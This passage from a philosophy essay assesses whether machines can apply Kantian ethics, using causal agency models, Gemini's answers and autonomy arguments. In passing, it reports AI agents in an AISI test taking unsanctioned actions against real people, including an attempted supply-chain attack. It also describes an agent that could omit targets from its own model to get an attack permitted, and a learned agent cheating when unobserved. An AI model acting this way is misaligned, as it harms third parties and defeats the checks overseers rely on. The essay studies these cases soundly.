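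| Recognising what matters | a way to pick out the actions, people, effects and goals that belong in the model | no, because the modeller picks them |
| Acting on the verdict | a link between the verdict and what the machine does | no, because another component has to provide it |

### Reasons as well as verdicts

A machine needs only a list of actions marked "permissible" or "forbidden" to give verdicts, but the list wouldn't cover new cases. HERA can judge new cases, and its verdicts change if we change the principle. Even Schönecker, who denies that computers can have practical reason, accepts in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings* that a machine could probably run Kant's universal law test, at least if the test looks for a logical contradiction.

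A machine can give a reasonable verdict with the wrong reasoning. Sanwoolu (2025) told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to apply the categorical imperative as a Kantian would. Gemini's answer was that Harry's maxim was to use the oven even though it wastes energy, and that this maxim fails because resources would run out if everyone acted on it. Sanwoolu points out that this reasoning appeals to bad consequences, whereas Kant's test is whether Harry can will the universal law without contradiction. A Kantian would say that he can't, because he will sometimes need the resources that everyone else would have used up.

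When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini offered three:

- using whatever appliances are available, which it thought would probably fail the test;
- using this oven because he cannot afford a better one, which it thought might pass or fail;
- using it this one time while working towards something more sustainable, which it thought was more likely to pass.

Sanwoolu takes the maxim about cost as a sign that Gemini can simulate sensitivity to context. But the question did not give Harry's reason for using the oven, so Gemini could not determine which maxim was his. It reached several verdicts on one act and had no way to choose between them. It also favoured "this one time", which is odd for a Kantian, since Kant described wrongdoers as making an exception for themselves "just for this time only". The exchange dates from 2024, and current models would probably reason better, but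 they would still need Harry's reasons.

### Noticing what matters

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives an example of how hard it is to choose the facts. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence. If the court convicted an innocent person, though, the punishment is wrong. Dancy objects to Kant that a test for maxims does not determine which of these facts to put in the maxim. Lindner and Bentzen's test has the same gap. If a model of the punishment has no variable for guilt, the test gives the same verdict for the guilty and the innocent.

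Barbara Herman argues that people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up. These rules draw attention to certain features of a situation without settling how much each one counts. Sanwoolu prefers to rely on what Kant called judgement, the ability to see that a particular case falls under a general rule. In her example, you promised Toby 5,000 dollars under duress. You start from the maxim of keeping promises, notice the duress, revise the maxim to allow breaking promises you were forced to make, and then test the new maxim.

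Schönecker considers an argument that no computer could have this ability. Kant observed that if we needed a rule for applying each rule, we would need another rule for applying that one, and so on forever. Judgement must therefore work without a rule at some point, whereas computers have only rules. But Schönecker is not prepared to defend the argument. Judgement isn't random either, and our quick intuitions may come from unconsciously weighing considerations according to rules.

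Sanwoolu accepts that machines lack judgement in Kant's sense, but argues that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, have something that serves the same function. A mechanism called self-attention lets a transformer weigh how relevant each word is to the others, so it can treat "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares putting a word in the right category to putting an action under the right rule.

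The comparison is weak, because a model could interpret the sentence "the court convicted an innocent man" correctly and still give that fact no moral weight. Models' responses to changes in a case are better evidence. Sauter and Schirmer found that vivid descriptions of suffering changed language models' verdicts even when the main outcome stayed the same. So the models are sensitive to context, but a good judge must also ignore context that doesn't matter. Researchers could test for both abilities by adding facts to a case one at a time, as Dancy does, and including some that should make no difference.

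McDonald raises a similar problem for Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, who want machines to gather facts with neural networks and judge them with logical principles. One of their principles requires an agent's action plan to be consistent with other people's plans. I would violate it if you were about to cross an empty street and I pulled you back. McDonald replies that it would also forbid taking the last slice of brie at a party when another guest wants it. Both acts stop someone from carrying out a plan, but only pulling you back seems wrong. The principle cannot explain the difference because it does not specify which plans other people are entitled to obstruct.

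McDonald thinks machines should rely more on the formula of humanity, and describes two cases that pass all of Kim and colleagues' principles but that McDonald thinks treat people merely as means:

- **Lock:** a driver agrees to a contract under which a car stays locked unless the driver is about to do whatever most benefits the most people.
- **Veer:** everyone agrees that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than there are people inside.

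We can check both with Lindner and Bentzen's test. For Lock, the equations are *lockedIn := signContract* and *othersBenefit := lockedIn*. If being locked in is bad for the driver and the goal benefits only other people, the driver is a means but not an end. Both readings therefore forbid signing the contract, as McDonald would want.

For Veer, the equations are *pedestriansDie := swerve* and *passengersLive := swerve*. The passengers would survive even if the pedestrians jumped clear, so the deaths do not help to save the passengers. If the affect relation attaches the harm only to the deaths, Reading 1 permits the swerve and Reading 2 forbids it, so the formula of humanity doesn't settle Veer until someone decides what counts as using a person. This supports McDonald's claim that telling a means from a mere means takes ethical insight, but it also makes the formula less helpful here than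 McDonald suggests.

McDonald's 2022 doubts about what machines can do have held up less well. McDonald thought a machine might need major advances before it could imagine a world where everyone acts on the same plan, but Gemini's answer about the oven already described one. The objection to separating facts from values is stronger. Whether someone is a person and whether someone is a mere means are both partly factual and partly moral questions, so a neural network that only gathers facts cannot answer them. The affect relation K is also partly factual and partly moral.

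### Freedom and moral feeling

Even a machine that noticed everything relevant might not be judging its duty in Kant's sense. Wright (2023) explains in *Humanity Compatible* that AI agents are called autonomous because their programming lets them learn for themselves how to act in many situations. Kant meant something stronger by autonomy, a will that gives itself the moral law instead of taking direction from desires or other people.

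Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no machine can meet this standard. They start from Kant's comparison of three kinds of being. Instinct determines what animals do. A perfectly good or "holy" will always does right, so telling it that it ought to makes no sense. Human beings are influenced by both desire and reason and can choose between them, so "ought" applies to them. Manna and Nath think a machine has no such choice, because it cannot go beyond its programming.

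They conclude that a machine's actions are amoral. Like the shopkeeper who charges fair prices out of self-interest, the machine may act in accordance with duty but never from duty. They add that programming the categorical imperative into a machine would turn it into a hypothetical imperative, an instruction for reaching some goal, in this case the happiness of the machine's users. *Kant y la cuestión del juicio moral* (2025) also calls machine actions amoral, because human programmers determine their ends.

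These arguments are better at showing that a machine deserves no moral credit than that its verdicts are wrong. Manna and Nath say that amoral actions are neither permissible nor impermissible, but the shopkeeper's charging a fair price is plainly permissible, even though it lacks moral worth. The argument about hypothetical imperatives confuses what a rule requires with why someone taught it. A parent might teach a child never to lie because honest people make friends more easily, but the rule "never lie" would still be unconditional.

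The claim that programmers set a machine's ends also no longer holds for trained systems. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned a goal its designers did not choose. Kant would still not call it autonomous, because its goal came from training rather than from its own reason.

Schönecker gives a short argument from freedom and a longer one from feeling. The argument from freedom is that duty presupposes a will that natural causes do not determine, whereas the laws of physics determine what computers do. A computer that behaved randomly would not be free either, because a free will follows its own law and does not act by chance. But human brains obey the laws of physics too. Kant's solution was that a person can be determined as a part of nature and yet free when considered apart from it. If being physical does not rule out freedom for us, we need some other reason to deny it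 to computers.

The argument from feeling has five steps:

1. Beings who can be tempted to do wrong experience the moral law as a command.
2. Reason tells them what the law requires, but they recognise that it binds them through a feeling of respect.
3. There can be no feeling without someone who feels it.
4. Computers feel nothing.
5. Computers therefore cannot understand the moral law as a command that binds them.

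Schönecker supports the fourth step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so her physical knowledge must have left something out. Schönecker says that we can know everything about how a computer works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

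That conclusion doesn't follow from Mary's case. If complete physical knowledge leaves out experience, then we cannot learn whether a computer has experience from knowing how it works. Schönecker admits that a computer might in principle have feelings, since our own minds presumably evolved from unconscious matter. He thinks this very unlikely because a computer is so primitive compared with a living cell, let alone a brain. He sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This may be right, but it is a claim about probability, whereas the chapter's subtitle states that practical reason *cannot* be artificial.

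The second step is useful even if computers do have feelings, because it separates knowing what duty requires from recognising that it binds us. A causal agency model deals only with what duty requires, so when the program returns "impermissible" for Bob's false promise, nothing in the model gives the machine a reason to care.

### A free machine might refuse

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, describes what caring might involve. Podschwadek's example is MU14, a service robot at a military facility, whose drunken colleague Frank is blocking a doorway. The robot has a built-in taser and may hold three beliefs:

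- **A:** tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
- **B:** tasering Frank is morally impermissible.
- **C:** it is morally good to accept B as a valid judgement of the plan in A.

These beliefs can be purely functional, so the argument does not depend on whether MU14 is conscious. A causal agency model can represent A as a structural equation, and a program can derive B as a verdict. Neither the model nor the program contains anything like normative endorsement, Podschwadek's term for C. A robot that spared Frank only to avoid being dismantled would behave correctly without C, but Podschwadek thinks it would deserve no praise.

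However, a robot that can endorse moral rules can also reject them. Podschwadek expects an intelligent agent to notice soon that moral rules can conflict and that they leave many cases undecided. It might respond by improving the rules, giving them less weight, or abandoning morality altogether. Manufacturers might try to stop it from questioning its moral rules, but that could be impossible without restricting the rest of its reasoning. If they succeeded, the robot would be good only in the sense that it performed its function well.

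The ability to reject rules can be useful as well as dangerous. If MU14 ran Lindner and Bentzen's test, it would forbid polite taxi rides and permit Bob to leave Alice to drown. A robot with good judgement should stop endorsing that test, but we could not count on it to reject only the bad rules. Even a robot that never rejected a rule would pose a risk. D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that the link between moral alignment and safe behaviour is weaker than people often think.

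Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that Kantians should not want to build such a machine. White's *Autonomous Reboot* sets out the argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to create a free moral agent, they have made a tool that will always need human direction. If they succeed, they have violated the categorical imperative by creating a person merely as a means. They would also owe the machine respect and rights like those of human beings, which Tonkens assumes they do not want to grant. A free agent might also act unethically, which conflicts with machine ethics' aim of building robots that *always* act ethically.

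Tonkens is right that these aims conflict, but whether the makers treat the machine merely as a means depends on why they create it and how they treat it. Parents who hope that a child will take over the family business do not treat the child merely as a means if they also care about the child's own good and accept a refusal. Similarly, a company would wrong a free machine by forcing it to work, but perhaps not by creating it and letting it choose whether to work. White argues that engineers would not violate the categorical imperative by making such agents, and that we would have to give rights to the right kinds of machine. If a machine had dignity, its makers' reluctance to grant it rights would not count against White's view.

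### From a verdict to an action

An agent can fail to act on a verdict without rejecting any moral rule, but this is hard to distinguish from failing to notice the morally relevant facts. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. The technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts 19 instances in 122 attempts. AISI knew of no real-world harm and was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people.

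In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI examined the most serious case, in which an agent attempted a supply-chain attack (reaching a target by tampering with software it depends on). If the agent did not realise that it was dealing with real people, it failed to recognise what mattered, and better information might have stopped it. Better information would not have helped if the agent did realise this, judged the attack impermissible and carried on, because it was then failing to act on its own verdict.

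We cannot tell from the attack alone which of these happened. To find out, researchers would have to tell the model that the target is a real person, ask it whether the attack is permissible, and see whether it still attacks. The timing of the question matters, because a model might answer sensibly when asked but never consider the question while it works. If asking just before the attack made it stop, it had probably not been considering the question before. The wording also matters, because calling an attack harmful is not the same as calling it impermissible. A surgeon who amputates a leg harms the patient, but the amputation can be permissible.

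A causal agency model cannot motivate a machine to follow a verdict, but a designer can build the machine so that it does. JUNO, for example, performs only actions that HERA classes as permissible, so it does not have to care about the verdict. This works only if HERA receives an accurate model of every action. If the agent wrote the model itself and left the target of an attack off the list of patients, HERA might permit the attack.

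Fear of punishment makes many people do their duty when they would rather not. *Can Artificial Intelligence Be a Member of the Moral Community?* (2025) argues that this would not work on AI, because AI has no genuine self-interest that a punishment could harm. If that is right, designers have even more reason to build the link between duty and action into the system.

### Duties that do not require a motive

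Sanwoolu thinks machines can follow Kantian principles even though they are not moral agents. A child who tells the truth because a parent insists on it acts well, even if the child doesn't yet understand why honesty matters. We also judge how well a sniffer dog does its job without blaming it when it misses something. Sanwoolu therefore wants AI to be morally constrained but not morally accountable. Other philosophers have argued that duties cannot apply to something that isn't a moral agent, but Sanwoolu replies that we can keep the principles without the praise and blame.

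This is a good answer to the arguments about freedom and feeling, but Sanwoolu's choice of principle causes a problem. She uses the formula of universal law because the other formulas involve the agent's will and rationality. She expects all the formulas to give the same results, but their formal versions do not. For example, the universal law test permits giving Alice flowers to please Celia, while Lindner and Bentzen's humanity test forbids it. The universal law test also needs a maxim, which usually includes a purpose. If a machine has no purposes of its own, someone has to supply one. Hooker and Kim do this by treating the programmer as the agent.

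Sanwoolu suggests that a machine could learn by inferring a Kantian agent's values from its behaviour. But an honest shopkeeper and a self-interested one charge the same prices as long as honesty is profitable. A machine that learned the self-interested shopkeeper's values would behave well until it had a chance to cheat without being caught. Even a machine that gets no credit for its motives has to learn the right values, because its values affect what it does in new situations.

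Ava Thomas Wright's chapter "Rightful Machines" (2022) lowers the requirements further by limiting machines to what Kant called duties of right. These concern outward conduct, such as keeping contracts and respecting property, and a person can fulfil them from any motive. In a passage quoted by Sanwoolu, Kant says that right involves only narrow duties, while ethics also includes wide duties, which require judgement about how to apply a maxim in particular cases. A machine limited to duties of right would therefore need no moral motive and would face fewer of the cases that are hardest to judge.

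The humanity model does not fit this proposal as it stands, because its verdicts depend on the agent's goals. Suppose we delete every goal set, so that only outward conduct is left:

- Under Reading 1, nobody is a means, because there are no goals for anything to bring about. The test permits every action, including murder.
- Under Reading 2, everyone whom the action knowingly affects is a means, and nobody is an end. The test forbids every action that affects anyone, including giving someone flowers.

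A checker for duties of right cannot ignore an agent's goals, but it may not need all of them. Bob's wish to please Celia explains why he gives Alice flowers, but no duty of right depends on it. His plan to keep Alice's 100 dollars does matter, because it makes the loan a fraud and not just a debt that he later fails to pay. The checker would have to consider goals that determine what the agent is doing and ignore the agent's further reasons. Lindner and Bentzen's goal sets do not distinguish between the two. The checker would also need information about what people are entitled to. Alice has a right to her money but not to Bob's affection, and the affect relation cannot express this because it records only what is good or bad for people.

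Some duties can be applied without knowing the agent's goals. In the chapter after Schönecker's, Elke Elisabeth Schmidt argues that Kant would forbid diverting the trolley, although she acknowledges that most interpreters disagree. She reasons that we have a narrow duty not to kill innocent people and only a wide duty to save them, so the duty not to kill the one person takes priority. To apply this argument, a program needs to know that pulling the lever kills someone, but not why the agent pulls it.

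It also needs to know whether *not* pulling the lever kills anyone. Foot's original example was about the trolley's driver, who she thought would kill the five by staying on course. The driver's duty not to kill therefore counts against both options, and he should choose the track with fewer people. Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander, who did not set the trolley in motion and would only let the five die. Schmidt asks which of the two a programmer of self-driving cars resembles. In HERA, the answer would determine whether *refrain* belongs in the equation for the five deaths, and the modeller has to decide this before the program can apply the duty.
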